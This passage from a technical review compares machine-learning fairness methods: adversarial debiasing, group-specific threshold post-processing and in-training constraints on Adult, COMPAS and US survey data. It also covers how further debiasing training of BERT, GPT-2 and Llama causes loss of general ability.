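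| Dataset and method | Gap up to 0.1 | Up to 0.02 | Up to 0.01 | Up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, adversary | 85.13% | 84.33% | 75.43% | 75.43% |
| Adult, adversary with a fixed original model | 85.26% | 84.23% | 83.53% | none |
| Adult, constraint | 85.32% | 84.18% | none | none |
| COMPAS, adversary | 74.62% | 74.62% | 73.48% | 53.12% |
| COMPAS, adversary with a fixed original model | 74.34% | 73.48% | 72.44% | 72.44% |
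| COMPAS, constraint | 75.19% | 73.86% | 73.39% | 73.39% |

"None" means that no model met the threshold. The figures of 75.43 and 53.12 per cent are what a model scores by always predicting the more common outcome. Because these are the best results at each threshold, no ordinary adversarial model that met the strictest threshold did better than a model that always gives the same answer.

For the second method in the table, Begley and colleagues first trained an ordinary model and froze it. They then trained a second network to produce a correction for each person, which they added to the original prediction on the log-odds scale. For example, if the original model gives someone a probability of 0.70, the log-odds are 0.85. A correction of −0.5 lowers these to 0.35, a probability of 0.59. The adversary trains only against the correction, and a correction of zero leaves the original prediction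 unchanged.

This prevented the collapse. At a gap of 0.01 on Adult, the corrected model was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary adversarial one, and at a gap of 0.005 on COMPAS it was 19.3 points more accurate. Equalised odds did not require the ordinary model's losses, since the corrected model met the same threshold without them. Begley and colleagues say this is because the frozen model is already a good solution for accuracy and keeps the corrected model near it.

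The ordinary method could also avoid the collapse. Under demographic parity, which a constant answer would also have satisfied, its accuracy on Adult declined smoothly from 84.65 per cent at a gap of 0.1 to 83.15 per cent at 0.005. With their schedule for α and the step size, Zhang and colleagues' own model reached an equalised-odds gap of about 0.011 at 84.5 per cent accuracy, which was almost at the threshold where Begley and colleagues' version failed.

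Freezing the original model is also practical for large models, because the developer does not have to repeat an expensive training run and can correct a model that is only available remotely. However, these experiments used neural networks with a few dozen units per layer and yes-or-no predictions, for which a correction is a single number.

### Random seeds and the adversary's weight

Two training runs with identical settings can give different models, because the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. An adversary could increase this variation. If the predictor and adversary oscillate around a solution without reaching it, the result depends on where they started and when the developer stopped training. Zhang and colleagues trained their Adult model once with debiasing and once without, so their figures do not show how much chance affected the results.

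Begley and colleagues varied the depth of both networks, the predictor's learning rate, the length of training, the number of adversary steps per predictor step and the adversary's weight, and ran each combination five times. Among models with a similar level of fairness, the best accuracy was about the same with and without a frozen original model. But ordinary adversarial training generally gave lower average accuracy and more varied results on both Adult and COMPAS. Developers who train many models and keep the best one may therefore lose little accuracy, but training only once risks producing a less accurate model. The comparison pools different seeds with different settings, so it cannot be used to isolate the variation due to seeds.

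Training stability still depends on the adversary's weight in recent work. In *When Popularity Fails*, Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026) trained a film recommender on about a million ratings, with adversaries that tried to recover demographic attributes from the model's internal representations. They rated training as stable at a weight of 0.001, moderate at 0.01 and unstable at 0.1. As the weight rose, the hit rate, the share of cases in which the film a user watched next was among the top ten suggestions, fell from 8.01 to 7.55 and then 6.98 per cent. A parity score for film genres, where higher is fairer, also fell, from 0.689 to 0.621 and then 0.530.

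Utility and the parity score both got worse at the larger weights, which points to a failure of training. If the larger weights had traded utility for fairness, the parity score would have risen. Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult showed a milder version of this pattern at its highest adversary weight.

At the lowest weight, the adversary does not seem to have reduced the recommender's utility. Without it, the hit rate was 7.92 per cent and the parity score 0.415, and adding the adversary improved both. Elsewhere Raj and colleagues report a 2.1 per cent loss of utility at that weight, which does not match this comparison. They give only one result for each weight, so small differences between the figures could be due to chance, and they do not define "unstable" numerically.

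### Whether other fairness objectives share the problem

*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) divides in-training methods into fairness constraints, adversarial training and adaptive reweighting, which changes how much each example counts as training proceeds. Begley and colleagues attribute unstable training in general to the tension between accuracy and fairness, and say the instability is worst with an adversary. However, this tension alone does not make training cycle instead of converging.

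Replacing the adversary in the toy game with a fixed penalty of λw²/2 leaves only one player, and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. Training then diverges if ηλ is greater than 2, which at η = 0.1 means λ above 20, but a small enough step size prevents this. In the bare two-player game, simultaneous steps diverge at every constant step size. A penalty can still produce a poor model if λ is too large, as happened with Bordia and Bowman's language model, but a bad compromise is easier to diagnose than a failure to converge because the developer can check whether a single loss is falling.

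Enforcing a hard constraint can resemble training against an adversary. When an algorithm enforces a constraint by adjusting λ during training, the model minimises the task loss plus λ × (gap − ε), where ε is the largest gap allowed, and the algorithm changes λ to maximise the same quantity. Because λ multiplies the gap just as u multiplies w, λ and the gap can keep changing in response to each other, as u and w can.

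Averaging is one remedy. Gidel and colleagues showed that when the players in the toy game take turns, the average of their positions converges to the solution even though the players do not. Agarwal and colleagues' constraint method, which Begley and colleagues included in their comparison, uses a related idea. Its final classifier is randomised and draws on several models instead of only the last one. In the comparison, this method never collapsed to a constant answer, but on Adult it missed the target, producing no model with an equalised-odds gap of 0.01 or less.

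Reweighting can add another competing objective to adversarial training. *On the Fairness Road* (Grari, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained against an adversary for demographic parity on the Adult and COMPAS datasets could look fair on average and still treat the sexes or races very differently within some age groups, especially small ones. The paper's method gives more weight to people whose sensitive attribute the adversary predicts most easily. It has to limit how uneven the weights become, because otherwise training could become unstable and concentrate on a handful of people.

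Begley and colleagues' results for demographic parity on Adult do not support Grari and colleagues' view that adversarial learning is the most powerful in-training approach. At a gap of 0.01, accuracy was 83.15 per cent with an adversary, 83.29 per cent with the constraint method and 83.30 per cent with a simple adjustment to a finished model's outputs, although the adjustment needs to know each person's sex when it makes a decision. An adversary is more useful when the developer has no formula for the bias, for example when information about sex is scattered across thousands of numbers inside a network. When the bias is a gap between two rates or two word probabilities, the developer can measure it directly and penalise it without training an adversary.

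## Eleven thousand models on US survey data: in-training methods against adjusted thresholds

A developer can also make a classifier fairer after training by giving each group its own threshold, the score above which the classifier answers "yes". This form of post-processing doesn't change the model's weights, takes seconds and cannot diverge. If it works as well as in-training debiasing, the extra computation and instability of in-training methods are unnecessary.

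Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on US survey data to compare in-training methods with adjusted thresholds. Adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried. Hardt had a stake in the result because he co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed this use of thresholds, but he and Cruz published their code and the results for every model.

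### How group-specific thresholds work

Suppose a bank scores 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. The score is the probability that the applicant will repay.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| A | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| A | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| B | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 36 |

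With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the bank makes 156 correct decisions out of 200. The true positive rate is 90 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, and the false positive rates are 40 and 10 per cent. The bank therefore misses equalised odds by 30 percentage points.

Raising group A's threshold to 0.7 gives both groups a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 gives both groups rates of 90 and 40 per cent. Either change leaves 150 correct decisions and lowers accuracy from 78 to 75 per cent, so the bank cannot use accuracy to choose between them. But the first is levelling down, since it refuses 30 more people in group A and approves nobody new in group B.

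The bank could also settle for a smaller gap. If it approves a random half of the group B applicants who score 0.4, the gap falls to 15 points and the expected number of correct decisions is 153. Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. A developer who requires exact equality may have to make some decisions at random, but in Cruz and Hardt's illustration, allowing a gap of five points made this unnecessary.

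### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that two faults distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers usually applied thresholds to reach exact equality, while the in-training methods left some gap and so gave up less accuracy. The methods also started from different models, some of which predicted better even before anyone tried to make them fair.

Their remedy for the second fault is unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair and choose the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's scores are.

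Suppose a rival to the bank's model, trained for equalised odds, gives every applicant a score of 0.8, 0.45 or 0.1 and approves those above 0.5. In group A, 46 people score 0.8, of whom 42 would repay. In group B, 34 people score 0.8, of whom 28 would repay. Both groups have a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Another 20 people in group A score 0.45, and 12 of them would repay, so unprocessing lowers that group's threshold to 0.4, for a net gain of four correct decisions.

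| | Correct decisions out of 200 | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's model, one threshold | 156 | 30 points |
| Bank's model, group thresholds | 150 | 0 |
| Rival trained for fairness | 160 | 0 |
| Rival after unprocessing | 164 | 20 points |

Most of the rival's advantage comes from better predictions rather than from in-training debiasing. It leads by ten correct decisions when both models have to be fair, and by eight when neither does. Setting group A's threshold back to 0.5 turns the unprocessed rival back into the fair one, so an ordinary model with equally good scores could also reach 160 correct decisions with thresholds alone.

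At a demographic parity gap of 0.005 on the COMPAS reoffending records, Begley and colleagues' adversarial model was 74.15 per cent accurate and a post-processing method 72.35 per cent. This comparison also needs care because the adversarial figure is the best of many runs, which favours methods with more settings to vary. Running each method with a single group of settings can mislead too, because fairness scores are sensitive to the settings. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) criticises a 2023 benchmark for doing this.

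### What Cruz and Hardt tested

Five of the six datasets came from the 2018 American Community Survey, and each had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, changes of address and employment. The sixth dataset was a survey of medical spending with about 49,000 records, and the task was to predict which people would use medical services heavily. Race was the sensitive attribute throughout. Cruz and Hardt ran experiments on each of the five larger datasets twice, once with four racial groups and once with only White and Black people. Together with the medical survey, this made 11 scenarios.

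They used four learners: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each one alone and with the compatible fairness methods, two of which alter the data and three of which act during training. This gave 20 combinations. For each scenario they trained 50 models per combination with randomly chosen settings, then followed four steps:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on a validation set.
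2. Pick the most accurate one.
3. Find its best group thresholds for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In all 11 scenarios, no original model was more accurate than the adjusted thresholds at the same gap by more than the statistical uncertainty. The evidence is strongest on the income task with four groups, where the most accurate model had an equalised-odds gap of 38 points to remove. It is weaker on the medical survey, where the margins of error were wide. The employment and change-of-address tasks with two groups had gaps of under one point before any correction, so they hardly test a fairness method.

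An ordinary model did not always have the best scores. With four groups, the most accurate model for changes of address came from an in-training method, and those for commuting time and employment came from a method that alters the data. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes predict better because they use more computing. Once unprocessed, models trained for fairness had about the same accuracy and gap as ordinary models on the income task. Debiasing had changed their decisions without noticeably damaging their scores, which is evidence against the claim that it harms what a model learns.

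The study covered only equalised odds and did not include adversarial debiasing, so it provides no direct evidence about the method most often criticised as unstable.

### Why exponentiated gradient is slow

One of the best in-training methods in the study was exponentiated gradient, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It enforces a hard constraint by training the same kind of classifier repeatedly:

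1. Train a classifier and measure how far it violates each fairness constraint.
2. Increase the weight on the constraints it violates, by a larger factor for larger violations.
3. Turn these weights into a cost for each possible answer on each training example, and train a new classifier to minimise the total cost.
4. Repeat until neither the weights nor the classifier can improve much. The final classifier makes each prediction with one of the trained models, picked at random.

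For demographic parity, this is close to setting thresholds. Suppose a third of the people are women and the model selects too few of them. The weights might lower the penalty for answering "yes" by 0.2 for a woman and raise it by 0.1 for a man. If the correct answer for a woman is "yes" with probability p, then "yes" has an expected penalty of (1 − p) − 0.2 and "no" has one of p, so "yes" has the lower penalty when p is above 0.4. For a man, the cut-off is 0.55. If the classifier has each person's sex as an input and estimates p well, the retraining produces two thresholds that the developer could have set directly.

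On the income data, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the gradient-boosted trees it started from. Calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready. Not all in-training methods are slow, however. FairGBM, which builds the constraint into boosting, took only slightly longer than ordinary training and was also among the best methods.

Another reason exponentiated gradient suits large models badly is that the developer has to store all the intermediate models to make predictions, as *FIFA* (2022) points out. Cruz and Hardt allotted these runs 64 gigabytes of memory, while the minimum for other methods was 16.

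Agarwal and colleagues found that their method matched or beat adjusted thresholds on four smaller datasets, sometimes with lower error at similar fairness. They held the learner fixed, so unequal starting models cannot explain that result. Their datasets had about 8,000 to 60,000 records, and adjusted thresholds may do worse when a model has too little data to estimate probabilities well.

### When thresholds are enough

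Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give a theoretical reason for the findings. They prove that using a separate cut-off for each group, which Zeng and colleagues found to be the best rule for demographic parity, also gives the best decisions under many other fairness measures. For some measures, the best rule selects people with lower probabilities ahead of those with higher ones, which many people would find hard to defend.

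They also compared adjusted thresholds on a logistic regression with an in-training method, using the Adult income records. Neither model had sex as an input, but the thresholds applied afterwards depended on it. Adjusting thresholds gave clearly better trade-offs between accuracy and equal selection rates. The logistic regression was more accurate even when fairness was ignored and knowing a person's sex gave no advantage, so part of the difference came from the in-training method learning a less accurate classifier. When the in-training method reduced the gap in selection rates to five percentage points, it used details that correlate with sex to approximate a lower threshold for one sex and a higher one for the other. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) objects that post-processing can treat similar people differently. This experiment suggests that in-training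 methods can do so too, though less visibly.

Adjusting thresholds after training can fail if the model has discarded useful information. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which group membership predicts the answer slightly better than the only other feature. Suppose group membership is right 90 per cent of the time and the other feature 80 per cent. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier answers "yes" for one whole group and "no" for the other. No later correction can tell members of the same group apart, so enforcing equalised odds reduces accuracy to 50 per cent. A model trained to satisfy equalised odds would use the other feature and reach 80 per cent.

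The problem disappears if the model outputs probabilities. If the two features' errors are independent, people in the first group have a probability of 0.97 or 0.69, depending on the other feature, and people in the second have 0.31 or 0.03. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second then recovers the fair classifier, which is 80 per cent accurate. Woodworth and colleagues show that the failure can return when a model is too simple to use both features. Cruz and Hardt found no such case, perhaps because gradient-boosted trees estimate probabilities well on tabular data. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) cites a more general result, that post-processing matches in-training methods if the original model's probabilities are accurate within many overlapping subgroups.

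### Decisions without a group label

A more practical limit is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, and that information may be unavailable or unlawful to use. Many in-training methods need group labels only during training.

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *FRAPPÉ*. Like Begley and colleagues, they train a correction to a frozen model's scores. The correction is often a linear model, and it uses the person's other details in place of the group label. The training objective combines a fairness penalty with a term that keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. They prove that, for linear and logistic regression, this objective has the same solution as training the whole model with the penalty.

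The corrected models matched their in-training counterparts on several datasets. For one fairness penalty on Adult, producing the full range of trade-offs took 11.7 minutes, including the time to train the original model, compared with 85.4 minutes for the in-training version. When only a small share of the training records had group labels, the in-training version overfitted them and did little better than giving some people the favourable answer at random, while the correction kept its accuracy. But the correction also learns from a fairness penalty, so these results support debiasing with a small add-on more than they support abandoning such penalties.

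### Text classifiers and language models

Cruz and Hardt did not study images or text. For medical images, *OxonFair* (2024) cites a benchmark in which leading in-training methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training.

Results on text are less favourable to post-processing. Google researchers tested toxic-comment classifiers built on the language model PaLM 2 in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024). A classifier that used the model's internal representations wrongly flagged comments about Muslims 2.24 times as often as comments about Christians. Training it with a fairness penalty generally gave a better trade-off than adding a FRAPPÉ-style correction. The study used one dataset and did not test group-specific thresholds, so it does not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt, but it shows that a correction without group labels can perform worse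 than in-training debiasing.

When the language model itself answered "Yes" or "No", without further training, only the correction and prompt changes were possible. The correction reduced the disparity without severely reducing performance, while fairness instructions in the prompt had little effect.

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) extended the approach to models whose weights the developer cannot access, including GPT-4o. For each person, they asked the language model for the probability of each answer and each group, then trained a small fair classifier on those probabilities. On Adult, this gives four probabilities per person, compared with 4,096 numbers in the internal representation of a small Llama model. Classifiers trained on the four probabilities had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness when there were fewer than 1,000 training examples.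 With many more examples, classifiers trained on the internal representations did better, which suggests that the language model's answers had left out useful information.

The small classifier can use an in-training method such as exponentiated gradient with little compute, because the language model stays frozen. The developer still needs group labels for the training examples, but not when making decisions.

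All these systems score a fixed set of answers, and a developer can adjust the scores. A language model that writes a job reference makes hundreds of word choices, and the bias may lie in the kind of praise it includes or in what it leaves out. It has no single score to compare with a threshold, so the classifier results do not show that post-processing could replace further training for text generation.

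## Further training of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama on debiasing data: how general ability is lost

A classifier for the Adult income records learns a single task, and developers debias it on the same records. A language model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning by predicting words in a very large corpus. Developers usually debias it later, by training it further on a much smaller set of sentences, and the model can lose abilities that those sentences do not exercise.

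Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured a loss of general ability in RoBERTa, a language model trained on 160 gigabytes of text. They continued its training on 6.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia sentences about professions, including copies with the genders swapped. The model's average score on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, fell from 86.5 to 80.2. Its score on the GLUE test of recognising grammatical sentences fell from 64.1 to 38.9.

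### How new training overwrites old abilities

A neural network stores its knowledge of pronouns and its knowledge of grammar in overlapping sets of weights. Each gradient update changes the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of text, regardless of the effect on the model's other predictions. This does little lasting harm in pre-training, because the corpus is varied and later updates repair the damage. A small debiasing dataset lacks that variety, so the damage builds up, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

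Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 1. Its grammar error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so its grammar is perfect when the weights add up to 2. Its lean towards "he" is w₁, and the debiasing loss is w₁². Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 would remove the bias and keep the grammar perfect. But the debiasing loss does not depend on w₂, so training on that loss alone brings w₁ down to 0, leaves w₂ at 1 and raises the grammar error from 0 to 1.

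One of several remedies is to mix general text into the debiasing data. In the example, this adds the grammar error to the loss, so training reaches the solution with no bias and no grammar error.

Another way to limit forgetting is to penalise distance from the original model. If the total loss is w₁² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)², where the last two terms are the penalty, training stops at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The grammar error is only 0.25, but half the bias remains, because the penalty limits all change to the weights, including the debiasing.

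A developer can also freeze most or all of the original weights and train only a few others, often in a small added module. Suppose a new weight v affects only pronouns, so that the lean towards "he" becomes w₁ + v. Setting v to −1 removes the bias and leaves the grammar unchanged. Modules in real networks seldom affect only pronouns, so some forgetting usually remains.

### Bias scores that improve because the model gets worse

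Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five techniques on GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and on BERT and two related models, which fill in hidden words. Only two of these techniques train the model further. Counterfactual data augmentation trains it on Wikipedia sentences with demographic words swapped. Dropout trains it on ordinary Wikipedia sentences while randomly switching off parts of the network, which may stop it from learning unwanted associations between words.

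The other three techniques do not change the model's weights. Iterative nullspace projection and SentenceDebias subtract a gender component from its internal representations. During decoding, Self-Debias lowers the probability of words that would be more likely if the model were prompted to produce discriminatory text.

Meade and colleagues measured bias with StereoSet, a collection of sentences with three possible endings. For "our housekeeper is", the stereotyped ending might be "Mexican", the anti-stereotyped one "American" and the senseless one "computer". The bias score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no lean either way. The language modelling score is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful ending to the senseless one, so 100 is ideal. These are the results for gender:

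| Technique | Further training? | BERT: bias | BERT: language | GPT-2: bias | GPT-2: language | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.3 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 91.0 | 30.2 |
| Data augmentation | Yes | 59.6 | 83.1 | 64.0 | 90.4 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | Yes | 60.7 | 83.0 | 63.4 | 90.4 | 37.4 |
| Nullspace projection | No | 57.3 | 80.6 | 60.2 | 91.6 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | No | 59.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 89.1 | 31.9 |
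| SentenceDebias | No | 59.4 | 84.2 | 56.1 | 87.4 | 65.5 |

Further training made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, and its gender bias score rose slightly, so the loss of utility cannot be explained as a trade-off for fairness. SentenceDebias damaged text prediction the most, more than doubling GPT-2's perplexity without training the model, so in-training methods are not the only ones that reduce ability.

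Both forms of further training made BERT slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text, probably because they trained it on more Wikipedia text. With augmentation, BERT's average GLUE score barely changed, from 77.7 to 77.5, while GPT-2's rose from 73.0 to 74.2. The models were also trained on each GLUE task before the test, and Meade and colleagues suggest that this restored whatever the tasks required.

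They also point out that a model that picks endings at random gets a perfect bias score of 50, even though it is useless. A debiased model can therefore appear fairer because it has become worse at language, so a bias score means little without a measure of language ability.

### Losses on sentences about women

Damage from debiasing can also go unnoticed on GLUE, because many of its items have nothing to do with gender. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, searched nine GLUE tasks for items containing female, male or occupational words. Of 872 film-review sentences, for example, 187 contained a female word and 75 an occupation. They then debiased BERT while fine-tuning it on each task, and compared the drop in performance on all items with the drop on these subsets.

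With data augmentation, scores across the nine tasks fell by an average of 1.0 points on all items and 1.6 points on items with female words. The gap was widest for grammar judgements, where scores fell by 1.4 and 3.4 points respectively. Another method, which trains the model to keep gender out of its representations of occupations, raised the overall film-review score by 0.2 points but lowered the score on sentences with female words by about the same amount.

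Kaneko and colleagues next varied the share of training sentences with swapped pronouns from none to all. On the three largest tasks, the losses on items with gendered or occupational words grew with that share, so the swapping itself seems to do some harm. One reason is that a mechanical rule turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", which teaches the model something false.

The word counts may be too high. The search found male words in 98 per cent of the items in one question-answering task, which is implausible unless it also matched "he" inside words such as "the". If the female list had the same problem, the female subset contains many sentences that do not mention women, and the losses on sentences about women could be larger than reported. They would still have to be several times larger to match the losses that Fatemi and colleagues found in RoBERTa.

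### Training only a few weights

Fatemi and colleagues tried to prevent forgetting by freezing RoBERTa and learning new embeddings for 303 professions, which increased the number of weights by only 0.21 per cent. The model's average GLUE score was 83.3, compared with 80.2 when they trained every weight. Accuracy also rose more on Winogender, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to without relying on stereotypes about jobs. It went from 50.9 to 64.5 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent when they trained every weight.

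A developer could have avoided much of the remaining loss by monitoring both Winogender and GLUE scores and stopping early. After 20,000 training steps, the frozen model already scored 64.3 per cent on Winogender, and its GLUE average was 85.9, close to the original 86.5. The next 80,000 steps raised its Winogender score by only 0.2 points and lowered its GLUE average by 2.6 points.

Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022), in *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, froze more than 99 per cent of GPT-2's weights and trained the rest on 3,680 sentences. Some of these sentences paired professions equally with male and female pronouns, and others came in stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions. In their best version, which trained 0.66 per cent of the weights, the StereoSet bias score fell from 61.9 to 61.0 and the language modelling score rose from 91.1 to 92.3.

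These results are weaker evidence for freezing than they appear. When Gira and colleagues trained every weight on the same sentences, the language modelling score was 91.2, so this measure showed no forgetting that freezing could have prevented. The researchers also acknowledge that the training sentences resembled the StereoSet items, which may explain why the score rose. Freezing did shorten each pass through the data from 13.2 seconds to 9.0. But the fall in bias was small, and two versions that also trained the word embeddings raised the gender bias score from 62.7 to 64.7 and 66.1.

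Better training sentences had a larger effect. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, asked ChatGPT for sentences that contradict stereotypes. They froze each model and trained adapters, which are small layers inserted between the existing ones, on sets of 500 of these sentences. With sentences aimed at racial bias, they obtained these average StereoSet results:

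| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Language before | Language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.9 | 47.4 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| BERT | 57.0 | 55.0 | 84.2 | 81.5 |
| OPT-350m | 63.2 | 56.3 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| LLaMA-3B | 65.1 | 60.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 |

LLaMA-3B, with about three billion weights, and OPT-350m became less biased with no loss on the language measure. GPT-2 passed the neutral score of 50 and ended slightly biased against the stereotypes, which Han and colleagues count as further improvement. BERT had the worst trade-off, losing 2.7 points of language ability for a 2.1-point fall in bias.

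Han and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT's sentences differed too much from BERT's training text, so they showed ChatGPT the sentences that BERT had predicted best and worst and asked for new ones better suited to BERT. Training on the new sentences left the bias score almost the same, at 55.0, and reduced the loss of language ability to 1.9 points. Since the fairness goal had not changed, the choice of text caused at least the part of the original loss that was removed.

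Other studies also found limited losses when training small added modules or debiasing larger models. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) reports that training such modules reduced gender bias about as well as training every weight, and preserved the knowledge stored in BERT and GPT-2. The modules worked less well against racial and religious bias. *A Trip Towards Fairness* (2023) found no significant drop on any GLUE task after fine-tuning models from the LLaMA and OPT families to reduce bias, although such whole-benchmark scores are open to Kaneko and colleagues' objection.

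### The same sentences without the swap

A debiasing set is smaller and narrower than the original corpus, and it contains altered gendered words. To find out which difference causes the loss of general ability, a researcher can train a second copy of the model on the unaltered sentences for the same number of steps. Any loss in this control model comes from the narrow training, and any additional loss in the debiased model comes from the altered words.

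Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, built an experiment around this comparison. They drew three training sets from a collection of news commentary:

- sentences with gendered words, as published
- the same kind of sentences with the gendered words swapped
- sentences with no gendered words

They fine-tuned BERT and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about a billion weights, usually on 10,000 samples from each set. They measured bias with StereoSet, and forgetting by how much the model's prediction error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, exceeded the original model's. To test usefulness, they trained the models to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

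In BERT, the published and swapped sentences caused about the same amount of forgetting, and the resulting models classified reviews about equally well. Training the model on text that contradicted stereotypes was no more harmful than training it on text that contained them. Sentences with no gendered words, which had no fairness purpose, caused far more forgetting and much worse review classification.

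Liu and colleagues attribute the similar forgetting to accidental associations. A sentence might mention a cardiologist and ask patients to "give us a call this afternoon". Replacing "he" with "she" weakens the link between cardiologists and men, but training on either the original or the altered sentence also ties a pronoun to that neutral phrase. The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the two versions differ by only a few words, so most of the gradient updates are nearly the same.

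The bias scores confirm Meade and colleagues' warning. Training on swapped sentences brought BERT to a stable score of 50. Sentences without gendered words also brought it to 50, but then tended to push it towards reversed stereotypes. Even the published sentences lowered the score. Forgetting alone can therefore make a model look fair, and the stable score is better evidence that swapping the words had an effect beyond forgetting.

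Fatemi and colleagues had run the same control on RoBERTa and reported exact figures. The last column shows a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Training | GLUE average | Grammar | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 86.5 | 64.1 | 78.4 |
| All weights, unswapped text | 81.4 | 40.2 | 66.4 |
| All weights, swapped text | 80.2 | 38.9 | 60.2 |
| New profession embeddings only, unswapped text | 85.1 | 59.6 | 73.1 |
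| New profession embeddings only, swapped text | 83.3 | 50.5 | 68.7 |

When Fatemi and colleagues trained all the weights, the model lost 6.3 points on average. It lost 5.1 points even without swapping, so about four fifths of the loss came from narrow training. Freezing the model cut that part to 1.4 points, but swapping then lowered the average by another 1.8. Freezing therefore protects a model better against narrow text than against faults in the text.

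Some of those faults are easy to identify. For example, Fatemi and colleagues' swapping rule did not cover rare gendered nouns such as "spinster", so it changed the pronoun but not the noun. Better swaps might recover some of the lost general ability without reducing fairness.

The amount and variety of training also matter. Fatemi and colleagues debiased BERT on 7.1 gigabytes of Wikipedia text, almost half the 16 gigabytes they give for BERT's original corpus. They trained for 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, and the average GLUE score fell by only 0.7 points.

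The controls show that most of the loss in general ability comes from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, and that almost any narrow dataset would cause it. Debiasing itself causes a smaller loss, which Kaneko and colleagues found mainly in sentences about gender and occupations. Liu and colleagues found that published and swapped sentences caused equal amounts of forgetting, which does not support the claim in their summary that selectively forgetting stereotypes tends to increase overall forgetting.

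*Debiasing should be Good and Bad* (Morabito, Kabbara and Emami, 2023) proposes similar controls for prompt-based methods. One control reverses the instruction, for example by asking for rude text instead of polite text, and another replaces it with gibberish. If gibberish reduces bias as much as the real instruction does, the meaning of the instruction cannot be the cause.

### Why extra text and a penalty did not help

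Liu and colleagues also tested two common remedies for forgetting. In one experiment, they added sentences without gendered words to the swapped ones. BERT still reached a satisfactory bias score, but the more of these sentences they added, the more it forgot and the worse it classified film reviews. The same happened with Llama.

Adding general data solved the problem in the two-weight example but not in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, probably because of the data they added. The extra sentences came from the same news commentary, so they added training steps on a narrow source without restoring the range of text BERT had originally learned from. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* supports this explanation, since GPT-2 did better after debiasing on a public imitation of its own training corpus than on Wikipedia passages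 of the same length. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is therefore good evidence against adding whatever text is at hand, but it provides little evidence about repeating a sample of the original corpus.

The other remedy was a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. The penalty grows as the new model's probabilities for each possible word diverge from the original model's. Suppose the original model gives "he" 8 per cent and "she" 2 per cent, and debiasing makes both 5 per cent. The penalty is the same as for an accidental shift of the same size between "Monday" and "Tuesday", because it depends only on the probabilities and not on which change the developer wants.

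With a penalty weight of 0.1, BERT did not reach a satisfactory bias score, yet it forgot about as much as it had without the penalty and did no better on film reviews. One possible reason is that such a penalty usually applies only to predictions on the training sentences, so it cannot measure damage to abilities that those sentences do not use.

In Llama, by contrast, the penalty only partly prevented forgetting, and perplexity on WikiText was 40, compared with 19 for the original model. The penalty also stopped Llama from learning the swapped associations, so the model remained biased. Liu and colleagues did not test this version on film reviews, because the debiasing had failed. A penalty that applied only to sentences without gendered words might protect general ability while still letting the model's pronoun predictions change, but they did not try one.

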